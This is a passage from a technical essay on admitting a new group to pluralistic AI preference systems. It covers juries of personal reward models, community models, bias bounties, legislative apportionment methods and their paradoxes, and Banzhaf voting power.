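| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 9 under plurality and runoff, 4 under Borda and Copeland | 3 |

All four rules agreed in seven of the nine single-century cases but in only one of the three mixed ones. Freedman suggests the voting rule may matter more when jurors are more diverse. The evidence for this is thin, because the 20th-century jurors disagreed with each other almost as much as those in the mixed cases did, yet the four rules agreed on all three of their questions.

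The last column is more worrying for a new group. Jurors from the 21st century made up a third of the mixed jury and had accurate personal models, but the mixed jury's usual winner was never an answer that the 21st-century jury preferred.

### How far the jury can lag behind the population

Freedman also proposes a sliding-window jury. In each round the developer recruits N people from the current population and drops the jurors recruited ω or more rounds ago. Only the direction of a juror's weights affects the ranking, so an arrow of length one can represent each person. The distance between two arrows ranges from 0 when they are identical to 2 when they are opposite. The distance between two populations is how far the arrows must move, on average, to turn one population into the other.

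Freedman proved that the distance between the jury and the current population is at most the sum of three terms:

- **Estimation** is the average distance between each juror's fitted arrow and the arrow that describes that person best. More comparisons per juror reduce it.
- **Sampling** is the error from having a limited number of jurors. It shrinks slowly when there are many shared functions. With six functions, and at the rate that Freedman expects, halving it could take about 32 times as many jurors.
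- **Staleness** is (ω − 1)δ/2, where δ is the furthest the population can move in one round. With a window of five rounds and δ = 0.05, the jurors come from populations that are at most 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 away from the current one. The average is 0.10.

A longer window provides more jurors, which reduces the sampling term, but it increases staleness.

Admitting a group counts as movement in the population even if nobody has changed their mind. D is 9% of the enlarged population, so if its arrows point the opposite way from everyone else's, its arrival moves the population by 0.18. With δ = 0.18, the staleness term for a five-round window rises to 0.36. In the first round after D joins, only a fifth of the jurors come from a population that includes D, so D has about 2% of the jury. Its share reaches 9% in the fifth round.

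The window can also remove earlier groups. Suppose a developer surveys A, B and C in round one, only D in round two and only E in round three. With a window of two rounds, A, B and C have no jurors left by round three. Freedman's algorithm avoids this by sampling from the whole current population each time, so the developer has to keep surveying the earlier groups. The developer could instead replace a group's old jurors only when new ones from the same group are available.

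### Values that the shared functions can't express

The bound measures distance only within the fixed reward functions. Suppose answers differ in length and in how strongly they warn about health risks. The original raters disagreed about length but didn't care about warnings, so the developer learned only one reward function, for length.

A new group then joins whose true reward is 0.6 × length + 0.8 × warning. Its jurors can weight only length, and that weight will be positive. The group prefers a short answer with a strong warning to a long answer with no warning, by 0.8 to 0.6, but its jurors vote for the long one. The estimation term can still be zero, because Freedman defines each person's true arrow as the best fit within the shared functions.

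If differences between answers are spread evenly in all directions, these jurors will get 30% of pairs wrong. A group that cared only about warnings would do worse. Its weight on length would be close to zero, and noise would determine the sign, but its jurors would still cast full votes because the size of the weights doesn't affect the ranking.

An accuracy of 70% wouldn't alert the developer to the problem. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, predicted only 63% and 71% of held-out choices in two real datasets with the best direction shared by everyone. Their experiments, which Freedman co-authored, suggest a better test:

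1. Set aside some of D's comparisons, including ones on the prompts where D expects to differ.
2. Predict them in three ways: with the direction shared by the whole population, with D's own weights over the frozen functions, and with a new reward function fitted to D's other comparisons without that restriction.
3. If the unrestricted function is clearly better than D's weights, the frozen functions are missing something that D cares about.
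4. If neither is better than the shared direction, plant an artificial preference of known strength in a copy of D's data and check whether the same methods can find it. If they can't, there is too little data to draw a conclusion.

If the existing reward functions leave something out, the developer can add one for it and start every earlier juror at a weight of zero. The earlier jurors' votes won't change, but they may care about the new feature too, so the developer should eventually ask them. Freedman's method reuses questions from the original dataset. If the answers offered in those questions didn't differ in their warnings, no analysis of the replies will show what D wants.

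### Evidence from real raters

Eldagla and colleagues split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. They used parts of two datasets, PRISM, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and Community Alignment, with 15,000 from five countries. On Community Alignment, the shared part raised accuracy by three points over an ordinary reward model. The personal part changed accuracy by −0.07 points, indistinguishable from zero.

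The researchers then simulated adding newcomers by learning the shared functions from 140 people, freezing them, and fitting only the personal weights of 60 others. With five comparisons per newcomer, personal weights were 1.2 points less accurate than giving everyone the shared direction, and they never did better with up to 50 comparisons.

Their method can find personal preferences when they are strong. When they planted opposite preferences in two halves of the PRISM participants, accuracy on the planted preference rose from 54% to 83%. The real data may still contain weaker preferences, or ones that the underlying reward model doesn't represent. The result also concerns individuals, and pooling the comparisons of all D's members might reveal a difference that can't be detected in any single member's data. But if the fitted weights hardly differ between people, a jury's 30 votes are nearly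 identical, and admitting D adds more votes like them.

Earlier results looked much better. *LoRe* (Bose and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the low-rank method Freedman builds on, reported adapting to unseen users better than its rivals, but Eldagla and colleagues found a formatting error in its released code. The code stored chosen answers as plain text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen answer by its punctuation. Fixing this cut accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the ordinary reward model. LoRe also requires all weights to be positive or zero, which makes it hard to represent a newcomer who dislikes what everyone else likes. Freedman drops that requirement.

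*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) reports more encouraging results on two other datasets, where its method was the most accurate for unseen users even with only one comparison from each. It also argues that its shared functions generalise, because new PRISM users are distributed across them much as the original users are. This is weak evidence, since new users could be distributed this way even if the method failed to detect their distinctive values.

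Another option is to give the reward model a newcomer's choices as examples, without fitting any weights. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, proved that a simple one-layer version of this method can stay wrong about some newcomers however many choices it is given. Adding how long each person took to choose removes the problem, because response times carry information about how strong a preference is. The proof doesn't cover larger models or methods that fit weights, but response times are easy to record when surveying a new group.

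### A small model for each community

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng and colleagues, 2024) adds a new group's views to the main model's input. The developer trains a separate small language model on each community's text, and each of these models writes a comment on the user's question. For the Overton aim, the main model summarises all the comments. For the steerable aim, it picks the comment that best fits a requested perspective. For the distributional aim, it answers once per comment and averages the answer probabilities, weighted by community size.

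Adding a group requires training one more small model. The original six were trained on left, centre and right-leaning news and social media, mostly American. Feng and colleagues added a model trained on descriptions of Asian culture and, in a separate test, one for African culture. The system's distance from survey answers in the countries concerned fell by an average of 5.2% and 6.7% respectively, and they report that the fit to unrelated communities stayed the same.

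A larger change, adding models for cultures around the world, improved results on four of five tests but worsened them on questions from American surveys. The error there rose from 0.27 to 0.42 with Llama 2 as the main model. The earlier models hadn't changed, but on this test the main model has to choose one comment to follow, and the additions gave it more wrong ones to choose from.

The main model also doesn't have to use what a community model writes. On average, only 51% of the comments showed up in the final answer, and about a third of the answer's sentences didn't come from any of them. Each new group also adds computation, because every question goes to every community model.

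Later work has been less favourable. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on health questions with eight main models. In their usual, preference-trained versions, all eight covered more of the relevant values when a prompt asked for diverse views than when they used the method. ChatGPT covered 32% with the prompt and 18% with the community models. The method did relatively better at matching the distribution of answers in a population. The community models came from the original project and weren't trained specifically on health, so a group that joins with a model built from political news shouldn't expect it to help with questions about vaccines.

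*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) organises viewpoints by people's roles instead. *CuMA* (2026) keeps the main model frozen but replaces the comments with adapters, which it mixes according to a user's demographics so that conflicting values use different parameters. Adding a group would probably still require retraining the part that sets the mix, which all the groups share.

The harder problem is determining whether a community model represents its community. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) calls this a strong assumption that is difficult to test. A system can match the whole population's answers and still misrepresent each group. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A system that swaps the two groups' answers still matches the overall 50–50 split. Before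 admitting D's model, the developer should compare its answers with choices made by D's members, because text that a community publishes may come from a few vocal members.

### Bias bounties and pointer decision lists

Both designs above require the developer to build something for the new group. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) lets outsiders do it. Anyone may submit a rule that picks out a group of inputs, together with a model that makes fewer errors on them than the current model. The submitted model proves that improvement on that group is possible.

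The developer checks each submission on held-out data by multiplying the group's share of the data by the reduction in the group's error. For a group with 10% of the data whose error falls from 30% to 20%, the product is 0.01. If the product is above a threshold, the submission goes at the front of a list. An input that belongs to the group goes to the new model, and any other input continues down the list to the older models.

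Overlapping groups complicate this. Suppose one entry serves Norwegian speakers and another, added later, serves nurses. If the nurses' model is bad at Norwegian, Norwegian-speaking nurses are worse off, and the error for Norwegian speakers as a whole may rise. So after each update, the algorithm compares the new list with every older version on every earlier group. If an older version was clearly better for Norwegian speakers, the algorithm adds a repair at the front that sends them back to it. The result is called a pointer decision list because the repair only has to point to the older version, which is still further down the list.

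A repair may raise another group's error and trigger another repair. The process still ends, because every accepted entry lowers the overall error by at least ε/2, where ε is a tolerance the developer sets. That error can't fall below zero, so the list never has more than 2/ε entries. With high probability, no listed group's error ever exceeds its best earlier level by more than ε divided by the group's share of the data.

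That margin is wide for small groups. At ε = 0.01, it is 2.8 percentage points for a group the size of A and 11 for one the size of D. The proof's formula also requires about 1.3 billion held-out examples in the worst case, given 1,000 submissions and 95% confidence.

*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) tested the method with about 45 teams of students, who predicted people's incomes from US census data. It judged submissions on about 73,000 held-out examples. Only 20 updates, from 11 teams, were accepted, and the combined model's error was about 0.01% lower than the best single team's. One team automated its search and sent in 45% of all submissions, so a public version would need to limit how often people can submit.

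### Why the guarantee needs a common target

The trial used the same prediction target, income, for every group. Each person in the census data has one recorded income, so a model that makes the best possible prediction for each person is also the best possible model for every group. If an update helps nurses and hurts Norwegian speakers, some other model can do at least as well as the updated model for nurses and the old model for Norwegian speakers.

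When groups want different answers to the same question, no single model is best for all of them. Suppose the assistant must choose one value of x for users who haven't signed in. Group D submits 0.9, which lowers its loss, so the algorithm accepts it. Group A's loss rises, so a repair restores the old value. D can then submit 0.9 again, and the cycle never ends because no shared error falls at every step.

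Using the average loss over all the groups would stop the cycle, but it would raise A's loss when D joins, so A would lose its protection. Fixing this would require returning A's members to the old value, and the system can't tell who they are.

The guarantee holds again if users sign in and the target is what each user wants. An entry for D then affects only D's members, much like a separate adapter. The guarantee also holds for complaints that have a right answer, such as misread dialect words or wrong drug names. A developer could open a bounty for those and leave disagreements about values to a vote or a combination rule.

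Even then, a group can prove that the model serves it badly only if its members appear in the held-out data. Globus-Harris and colleagues list this as the main limitation of their method. If nobody has surveyed a group, the developer has to collect data from its members before a bounty can help.

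## Giving the new group its seats on a fixed or growing jury

A jury of personal models, like the one Freedman proposes, has a whole number of seats. Suppose a jury of 30 serves one group of 548 people and another of 2,452. Their proportional shares are 5.48 and 24.52 seats, so the developer has to round. When a third group joins, the rounding can move a seat between the first two groups even though neither has changed. Legislatures have had this problem since the 1790s, and much of the theory comes from arguments over the US House of Representatives.

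### Quotas and ways to round them

A group's quota is its share of the population multiplied by the number of seats. Hamilton's method, also known as the largest-remainder method, first gives each group its quota rounded down. It then hands out the remaining seats one at a time, starting with the group that has the largest fraction left over. In the example, the groups first get 5 and 24 seats. The last seat goes to the larger group, because its fraction of 0.52 is more than the smaller group's 0.48, so the groups end up with 5 and 25 seats.

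Divisor methods start from a number of people per seat, the divisor. The developer divides each group's size by it, rounds the results, and adjusts the divisor until the seats add up to the right total. The methods differ only in how they round:

- Jefferson's method, which many parliaments know as D'Hondt, rounds down.
- Adams's method rounds up.
- Webster's method, also known as Sainte-Laguë, rounds to the nearest whole number.
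- The Huntington-Hill method rounds up from the geometric mean of the two nearest whole numbers, √(a(a + 1)). Between 2 and 3 the cut-off is about 2.45. Between 0 and 1 it is zero, so every group gets a seat, however small.

Rounding down takes a larger share from a small group. A group entitled to 1.5 seats loses a third of its claim, while one entitled to 40.5 loses about 1%. *Fairness in Apportionment* (Young, 2004) totals the effect over the five US apportionments from 1791 to 1830, which used Jefferson's method, which rounds down. New York received 128 seats against quotas totaling 123.6, while Delaware received 6 against 8.5. Huntington-Hill slightly favors small states. If Congress had used it for all 22 censuses up to 2000, the smallest third of states would have received about 3.6% more seats than their quotas, compared with less than 0.1% under Webster's method.

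Congress nevertheless replaced Webster's method with Huntington-Hill in 1941. The two methods differed by one seat that year, which Huntington-Hill gave to Arkansas, a safely Democratic state, instead of Michigan. According to Young, every House Democrat outside Michigan voted for the change and every Republican voted against it. An AI developer can avoid this kind of fight by choosing the method before anyone calculates the seats. *Stability, Coalitions, and Schisms in Proportional Representation Systems* (Balinski and Young, 1977) similarly advises politicians to argue about the properties of methods and accept the seat numbers that result.

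### Three paradoxes of Hamilton's method

The Alabama paradox occurs when adding a seat to the total causes a group to lose one. In the 1880s, C. W. Seaton, chief clerk of the US Census Office, used Hamilton's method to calculate each state's seats for every House size from 275 to 350. Alabama got 8 seats in a House of 299 but 7 in a House of 300. The same calculation after the 1900 census covered sizes from 350 to 400, and Maine switched between 3 and 4 seats five times.

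For example, on a jury with ten seats, groups of 300, 300 and 100 people have quotas of 4.29, 4.29 and 1.43, so they get 4, 4 and 2 seats. With eleven seats, the quotas are 4.71, 4.71 and 1.57, and the groups get 5, 5 and 1. Every quota grew by 10%, which adds more to a large quota than to a small one, so the large groups' fractional parts overtook the small group's.

In the population paradox, a shrinking group takes a seat from a growing one. Young gives the example of North Dakota, the only state losing population in the early 1960s. Between 1960 and 1961 its quota fell from 1.541 to 1.519. Pennsylvania was growing, but more slowly than the country, so its quota also fell, from 27.576 to 27.350. Hamilton's method would have given the extra seat to Pennsylvania in 1960 and to North Dakota in 1961.

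The new-states paradox is closest to the problem of adding a group. When Oklahoma joined the United States in 1907, the House had 386 seats. Oklahoma's population entitled it to five, so Congress added five. Szpiro, in *Brand new state, Brand new state, gonna treat you great*, gives the figures under Hamilton's method:

| State | Quota with 386 seats | Seats | Quota with 391 seats | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
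| New York | 37.606 | 38 | 37.589 | 37 |
| Maine | 3.595 | 3 | 3.594 | 4 |
| Oklahoma | – | – | 5.175 | 5 |

Oklahoma gets exactly the seats that Congress added for it, and yet New York loses one to Maine.

Szpiro writes that the seat really moved, but this seems wrong. Caulfield explains in *Apportioning Representatives in the United States Congress* that Congress had already switched to Webster's method, and that clerks were only working out what the result would have been under Hamilton's. Young, in a paper for a Census Bureau symposium, also says that Congress effectively abandoned Hamilton's method after the dispute over Maine in 1901.

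### Adding a third group to the jury

Suppose a new group of 540 people needs representation on the jury of 30. The developer can add five seats for the group or keep the jury at 30. The table lists the seats for the groups of 548, 2,452 and 540 people, in that order.

| Method | Before, 30 seats | After, 35 seats | After, 30 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton | 5, 25 | 6, 24, 5 | 5, 21, 4 |
| Jefferson | 5, 25 | 5, 25, 5 | 4, 22, 4 |
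| Webster | 5, 25 | 5, 25, 5 | 5, 20, 5 |
| Huntington-Hill | 5, 25 | 5, 25, 5 | 5, 20, 5 |
| Adams | 6, 24 | 6, 23, 6 | 5, 20, 5 |

With 35 seats, Hamilton's method repeats the Oklahoma problem. The new quotas are 5.42, 24.24 and 5.34, so the spare seat now goes to the group of 548. The largest group loses a seat to another earlier group, even though the jury grew by as many seats as the newcomer received.

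Divisor methods are coherent, so this can happen under them only through a tie. If the newcomer takes exactly the seats that it brings, the earlier groups divide the rest as they did before. Adams's method gives the newcomer six seats instead of five, and the sixth comes from one of the earlier groups. A developer can avoid that by keeping the old divisor and letting it determine how many seats to add. Under Webster's method, a divisor of 100 people per seat gives the earlier groups their original 5 and 25 seats. The newcomer's 540 people divided by 100 rounds to 5, so the jury should grow by five.

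The jury can't keep growing forever, because each seat is another model to fit and run. The US House grew for decades, and in 1901 Congress chose 386 seats because no state would lose any at that size. The House has been fixed at 435 for most of the time since, so a state now gains seats only when others lose them. Growth also reduces the influence of groups that keep all their seats. The largest group keeps its 25 jurors, but its share of the jury falls from 83% to 71%.

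If the jury stays at 30, Webster's method takes all five of the newcomer's seats from the largest group. That group loses more seats than the 3.7 by which its quota fell because it started with slightly more than its share and ends with slightly less. It goes from 98 people per seat to 123, while the group of 548 stays at 110. Hamilton's method takes only four seats from the largest group, but it then gives the newcomer four seats for 540 people and the group of 548 five.

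### What Balinski and Young proved

An advantage of Hamilton's method is that it always stays within quota, meaning that every group gets its quota rounded down or up. In the last column, Jefferson's method gives 22 seats to the largest group, whose quota is only 20.8. Ideally, a method would stay within quota and also avoid the paradoxes.

Balinski and Young (1980), in *The Theory of Apportionment*, proved that there isn't one. Fix the number of groups at four or more, and the number of seats at three or more above the number of groups. Then no method can satisfy both of these conditions for all group sizes:

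1. Every group gets its quota rounded down or up.
2. If one group's size stays the same or grows relative to another's, the first never loses seats while the second gains them, except where there is a tie.

The theorem assumes that only the groups' relative sizes matter, not their names, and that a method gives every group its exact quota when all the quotas are whole numbers. It also assumes a technical condition on ties. Balinski and Young call the second condition population monotonicity, but in bargaining theory that name refers to a different condition, about arrivals.

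Their proof works by comparing two situations. Here is a version with four groups and seven seats, at 100 people per seat:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at first | 501 | 67 | 67 | 65 |
| People later | 399 | 200 | 50 | 51 |

At first, group 1 must get at least five seats to stay within quota. That leaves at most two for the other three groups, so the smallest, group 4, gets none. Later, group 1 can have at most four seats and group 2 must have exactly two. At least one seat remains for groups 3 and 4, and group 4 is now the larger of them, so it gets one. Group 1 has therefore lost a seat and group 4 has gained one, even though group 1 went from 7.7 to 7.8 times the size of group 4, so the second condition fails.

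The theorem leaves a choice between the two conditions. Only divisor methods satisfy the second for all numbers of groups and seats. They also avoid the Alabama paradox and are coherent, so the only guarantee they lack is staying within quota. Balinski and Young state in *The Webster Method of Apportionment* (1979) that no coherent method always stays within quota, so a developer who insists on quotas has to accept something like the Oklahoma problem. In 1977 they had proposed a "Quota method", which stays within quota and avoids the Alabama paradox. By 1979 they had dropped it because a group that grew relative to all the others could still lose a seat.

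They prefer Webster's method. It always stays within quota when there are three groups, and transferring a seat from one group to another after the allocation never brings both closer to their quotas. They also estimate that it would hardly ever break a quota in the US House.

Seat counts may stray further from exact quotas on AI juries than in the House, because a jury could easily have one big group and many tiny ones. Suppose 30 seats serve a group of 2,400 people and ten groups of 60. The large group's quota is exactly 24, and each small group's is 0.6. Webster's method gives each small group one seat and the large group only 20. Balinski and Young defend such results on the grounds that a seat matters more, per person, to a small group than to a large one. Giving the large group its other four seats would leave four of the small groups with none. That defence is reasonable if the ten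 groups really are distinct, but much less so if they are one group that registered ten times.

### Splitting and merging

Splitting or merging groups changes their total seats differently under each method. The table shows how many of the 30 seats the newcomer's 540 people get if they join as one group, two groups of 270, or eight groups of 67 or 68.

| Method | One group | Two groups | Eight groups |
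|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferson | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Hamilton | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Webster | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Huntington-Hill | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Adams | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Jefferson's method is the only divisor method under which a group never gains a seat by splitting, and Adams's is the only one under which groups never gain a seat by merging. Under Jefferson's method, small groups have a reason to merge. The groups of 548 and 540 people get eight seats in total if they stay separate and nine if they merge. Under Webster's method, they would get ten if separate and nine if merged.

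Under all five methods, two groups that merge gain or lose at most one seat. Webster's method has no general tendency to reward merging or splitting, so a group that doesn't know the final numbers can't count on gaining from a split. But organisers who know the numbers can gain several seats by splitting a group repeatedly, if they can make every part just large enough to round up to one seat. Huntington-Hill and Adams are easier to exploit, because even a group of one person gets a seat as long as there are at least as many seats as groups.

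Sweden's version of Webster's method, as Balinski and Young described it in 1977, raises the cut-off for a party's first seat from 0.5 to 0.7. With that change, the eight small groups would get no seats, and the newcomer could get at most six by splitting into equal parts. But a genuinely small community would also need more people to get its first juror.

For an AI jury, Webster's method with a higher first cut-off seems a sensible default if the developer checks new groups for overlap. Jefferson's method is safer if groups can register freely, though it favours large groups. With either method, before admitting suspicious groups separately, the developer should recalculate the seats with those groups merged. If merging them changes their combined total by several seats, the developer should examine the boundaries between them more closely.

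### Minimum seats and the European Parliament

A proportional jury may leave a small group with no seat, or with one juror who has to speak for everyone in it. Many legislatures therefore set a minimum number of seats. The US gives each state at least one House seat, and France has guaranteed each department at least two.

The European Parliament goes further and uses degressive proportionality. A larger country gets at least as many seats as a smaller one, but each of its members represents more people, apart from small rounding deviations. The EU treaties give each country between six and 96 seats and cap the total at 751. In the present Parliament of 720, Germany has 96 members for about 84 million people and Malta has six for a little over half a million, so a German member represents roughly ten times as many people as a Maltese one.

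Governments negotiate these numbers instead of calculating them by formula. Balinski and Young describe the 1976 deal, in which the nine-member Community promised each country at least the seats it already held. The promise was easy to keep because the Parliament was growing from 198 seats to 410. West Germany, the United Kingdom, Italy and France each got 81, although West Germany had eight million more people than France.

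The next enlargements will have less room. When the United Kingdom left in 2020, the EU gave 27 of the UK's 73 seats to other countries and held back 46, partly for future members. It has since used 15, which leaves 31. Montenegro, with about 600,000 people, would take the treaty minimum of six. Poland has 53 seats, so if Ukraine joined with a similar population, the existing members would have to give up at least 22 seats between them or change the treaty.

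A jury can follow the same idea by giving every group a few base seats and dividing the rest in proportion. In 2011, mathematicians meeting in Cambridge proposed a version for the European Parliament, with five base seats per country and a cap of 96 seats for any one country. With two base seats each and Webster's method for the rest, the three groups in the jury example would get 6, 18 and 6 seats. Base seats also give groups a reason to split, because the newcomer would have eight seats instead of six if it registered as two halves.

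### When rounding matters

These problems arise only because seats can't be divided. Training weights can take any value, so when the group of 540 joins, the two earlier groups' population shares shrink by the same factor, from 18.3% and 81.7% to 15.5% and 69.3%, and neither gains share from the other. The paradoxes also have smaller effects as the jury grows, because one seat is 3.3% of a jury of 30 but 0.1% of a jury of 1,000.

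Rounding matters most for small, long-lasting bodies, such as an expert panel or a standing jury of 15. It also matters for an answer with room for only three or four viewpoints. In a jury drawn at random from the whole population, chance matters more than rounding. The group of 548 would get 4.6 of the 30 seats on average, but the number would typically vary by about two between draws. The choice of rounding method becomes important only when each group has reserved seats, which remove that variation.

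If the developer draws a new jury for every question, it can also round quotas by lottery. A group with a quota of 4.64 gets five seats 64% of the time and four seats otherwise, so it averages 4.64 seats over many questions. This works less well for a single important decision, where the group may care more about its seats that day than its long-run average.

### The case for equal seats

The methods above only round whichever numbers the developer chooses, so the developer still has to defend making seats proportional to those numbers. Young recounts that some delegates to the US Constitutional Convention wanted to base seats on the taxes each state paid instead of its population. An AI developer could count a group's users, its whole population or the people affected by the system's answers, and each count would give a different allocation of seats.

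A more basic objection to proportional seats is that a jury may exist to bring different perspectives into a decision, and group size doesn't matter for that purpose. If an answer has room for three viewpoints, giving two of those places to the largest group mostly repeats the same view. Proportional seats may also leave small groups with little influence, since the largest group, with 20 of the 30 jurors, wins every majority vote on which its members agree.

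Equal seats would give each of the three groups ten. Each earlier group would lose five seats when the third arrived, and there would be no rounding or dispute about population figures. But the two small groups, with 1,088 people together, could then outvote the group of 2,452. The smallest group would have 4.5 times as many seats per person as the largest. The result would also depend heavily on who drew up the list of groups. If the jury grew to keep ten seats per group, a group that split in two would go from 10 seats out of 30 to 20 out of 40.

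Equal seats seem fairer when jurors propose or screen answers, because one strong objection from a small group can reveal a harm that the others missed. Equal seats are harder to justify when the jury picks a single default for everyone, since the result also applies to the largest group. A developer could use both, with an equal panel to decide which answers are acceptable and a proportional jury to choose among them.

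## Checking that votes give influence after a group joins

A developer can't tell from seat counts alone whether a newly admitted group can affect decisions. On a jury where three groups hold 20, five and five seats and each votes as a bloc, the largest group decides everything that needs a simple majority of 16 votes. If a decision needs 21 votes, the largest group has to win over one of the smaller groups, so both can affect the outcome.

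### Counting decisive votes

The Banzhaf measure describes a voter's influence on yes-or-no decisions. It is the share of all possible combinations of the other voters' votes in which that voter's choice settles the outcome. Dividing each voter's measure by the sum of everyone's gives the Banzhaf index, which adds up to 100% across all voters. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, trace the idea to Lionel Penrose in 1946. John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965.

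In the jury example with 21 votes needed, the two smaller groups can vote in four ways. The large group decides the outcome unless both vote no, so it decides in three of the four cases. Each smaller group decides only when the large group votes yes and the other smaller group votes no, which is one case in four. The index is therefore 60%, 20% and 20%.

Penrose also pointed out that a voter with no influence will still be on the winning side half the time by luck. A developer who counts how often a new group gets the result it voted for could easily mistake that luck for influence.

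In the running example, suppose each person has one vote, so groups A, B, C and D have 40, 35, 25 and 10 votes, and a simple majority of 56 decides. Any two of A, B and C can reach 56 without D, and none of them can reach it with only D's support. D therefore has an index of zero, despite holding 9% of the votes.

### Luxembourg and the paradox of new members

In 1958, Luxembourg's single vote in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, could never change the result. The Council had 17 votes in total, and a proposal needed 12 to pass. Every other country had an even number of votes, so without Luxembourg the total in favour could be 10 or 12 but never 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have decided the outcome.

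In 1973 the United Kingdom, Denmark and Ireland joined. The Council now had 58 votes, and a proposal needed 41 to pass. Luxembourg had two votes, a smaller share than before, but they could now decide the outcome because the other countries could reach exactly 40 without it. This happens when only the four largest countries vote yes, or when three of them vote yes with Belgium and the Netherlands, which accounts for five of the 256 ways the others can vote.

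| Country | Share of votes, 1958 | Banzhaf index, 1958 | Share of votes, 1973 | Banzhaf index, 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy (each) | 23.5% | 23.8% | 17.2% | 16.7% |
| United Kingdom | – | – | 17.2% | 16.7% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 11.8% | 14.3% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| Denmark, Ireland (each) | – | – | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Luxembourg | 5.9% | 0% | 3.4% | 1.6% |

In *Power and size*, Brams and Affuso (1976) called this the paradox of new members, meaning that an old member's voting power can rise when others join. They also found real cases in the US Electoral College. Felsenthal and Machover think Luxembourg's gains, which recurred in 1981 and 1995, came mostly from blunders in allocating the votes.

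The paradox also appears in the running example if decisions need two-thirds of the votes. Before D joins, the threshold is 67 of 100 votes. A and B can reach it together, but neither can reach it with only C, so C has no influence. After D joins, the threshold is 74 of 110. A and B still have enough votes, but so do A, C and D, who have 75. C's index rises from zero to 10%, the same as D's, while B's falls from 50% to 30%.

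A's index stays at 50%, even though A could settle the outcome in half of all cases before D joined and in five-eighths of them afterwards. The index only compares voters under the same rule, so the developer should use the undivided measure to compare influence before and after a group joins. For example, Ireland's index rose when Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, although its chance of deciding a vote fell.

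Simulations of small and medium-sized voting bodies suggest that the paradox is too common to dismiss as contrived. In the medium-sized bodies, though, the average gain was so small that the paradox may matter little in practice. For an AI system with three or four groups voting as blocs, the more serious risk is probably that a group's votes can never change the outcome, as was the case for Luxembourg in 1958.

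### Do people bargain as the index predicts?

Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2009), in *Gaining Power through Enlargement*, tested the paradox with 160 students, who played 480 games in groups of three or four. In each game, the group had to divide 120 points. The computer picked one member's proposal at random for a vote. If the proposal didn't get enough votes, the group tried again, for up to 20 rounds.

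A "strong" player had three votes and two "weak" players had two each. In one version, a proposal needed five votes to pass, so the strong player had a veto. In another, a proposal needed four, so any two players could pass one. The enlarged version added a newcomer with one vote and required five votes to pass a proposal.

The newcomer's arrival ended the veto, because the weak players could now win with the newcomer's help. Over the last four of ten games, weak players earned an average of 20.6 points with the veto and 30.6 in the enlarged version. The alliance that excluded the strong player seldom formed, but its possibility was enough to get the weak players better offers.

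Compared with the four-vote version, the strong player gained from the newcomer's arrival, even though the two had no reason to vote together. The weak players could no longer win as a pair, so they turned to the strong player more often.

*Enlargement and the Balance of Power* (Montero, Sefton and Zhang, 2005) reports an earlier experiment that used the same votes but let players make and change proposals freely. The table shows the strong player's average earnings in the last four games.

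| Version | Banzhaf prediction | Random proposer | Free bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, five votes needed | 72 | 79 | 91 |
| Three players, four votes needed | 40 | 41 | 47 |
| Four players, five votes needed | 50 | 51 | 69 |

The index ranked the three versions correctly in both experiments. Its values were close to the actual amounts in the first experiment but not in the second, so the bargaining procedure matters as well as the votes.

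These players were dividing a prize, as groups do when they bargain over annotators' hours, rather than choosing one answer for everyone. Felsenthal and Machover distinguish the two situations and argue that the Banzhaf measure is right for influence over a shared outcome. The Shapley-Shubik index is the usual measure of a player's expected share of a prize, though they doubt that it has a sound basis.

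### What the index leaves out

The calculation treats every combination of votes as equally likely, as if each voter flipped a coin. Political scientists such as Garrett and Tsebelis object that this ignores what voters want and how decisions are made in practice. Felsenthal and Machover reply that the measure is meant for designing rules, and compare equal voting power to equality before the law, which doesn't promise equal results. Some evidence also suggests that formal voting power affects outcomes. In *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union*, Petróczy and Csató (2026) cite an estimate that voting power explains up to 90% of how the EU budget was divided, though they add that its true role may be smaller.

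The objection is still strong for AI. Before D joins, any two of A, B and C form a majority, so the index gives each of them a third. But if they vote on x, B always wins, because it wants the middle value and either A or C will side with it against any other value. The index misses this advantage because it reflects only the voting rule, not the groups' preferences.

A developer with a jury of personal models can recount past decisions without a group's votes to see whether the results change, whereas a constitution's designers can't know how members will vote decades later. The index is most useful for finding groups that can never change the result, however they vote.

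### Choosing votes to match influence to size

A developer could also choose the votes so that each group's influence matches its share of the population. Some county boards in New York State have to do this. A 1967 court ruling held that representatives' power to affect legislation must roughly match the population they represent, and required boards that use weighted voting to support their plans with computer analyses.

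The results can be strange, as de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues show in *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor*. One of them had calculated votes for the 21-member board of Ontario County. For decisions needing three-quarters of the votes, the town of Victor, with 14.1% of the population, received 26.5% of the votes. Anyone with more than 25% can block such a decision alone, so a medium-sized town got a veto, even though its Banzhaf index almost exactly matched its share of the population.

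The coin-flip assumption causes this. If every member votes yes half the time, the yes votes usually come to about half the total and rarely get near three-quarters. When they do, a large member's influence is low relative to its votes, so the calculation has to assign it many more votes to reach the target.

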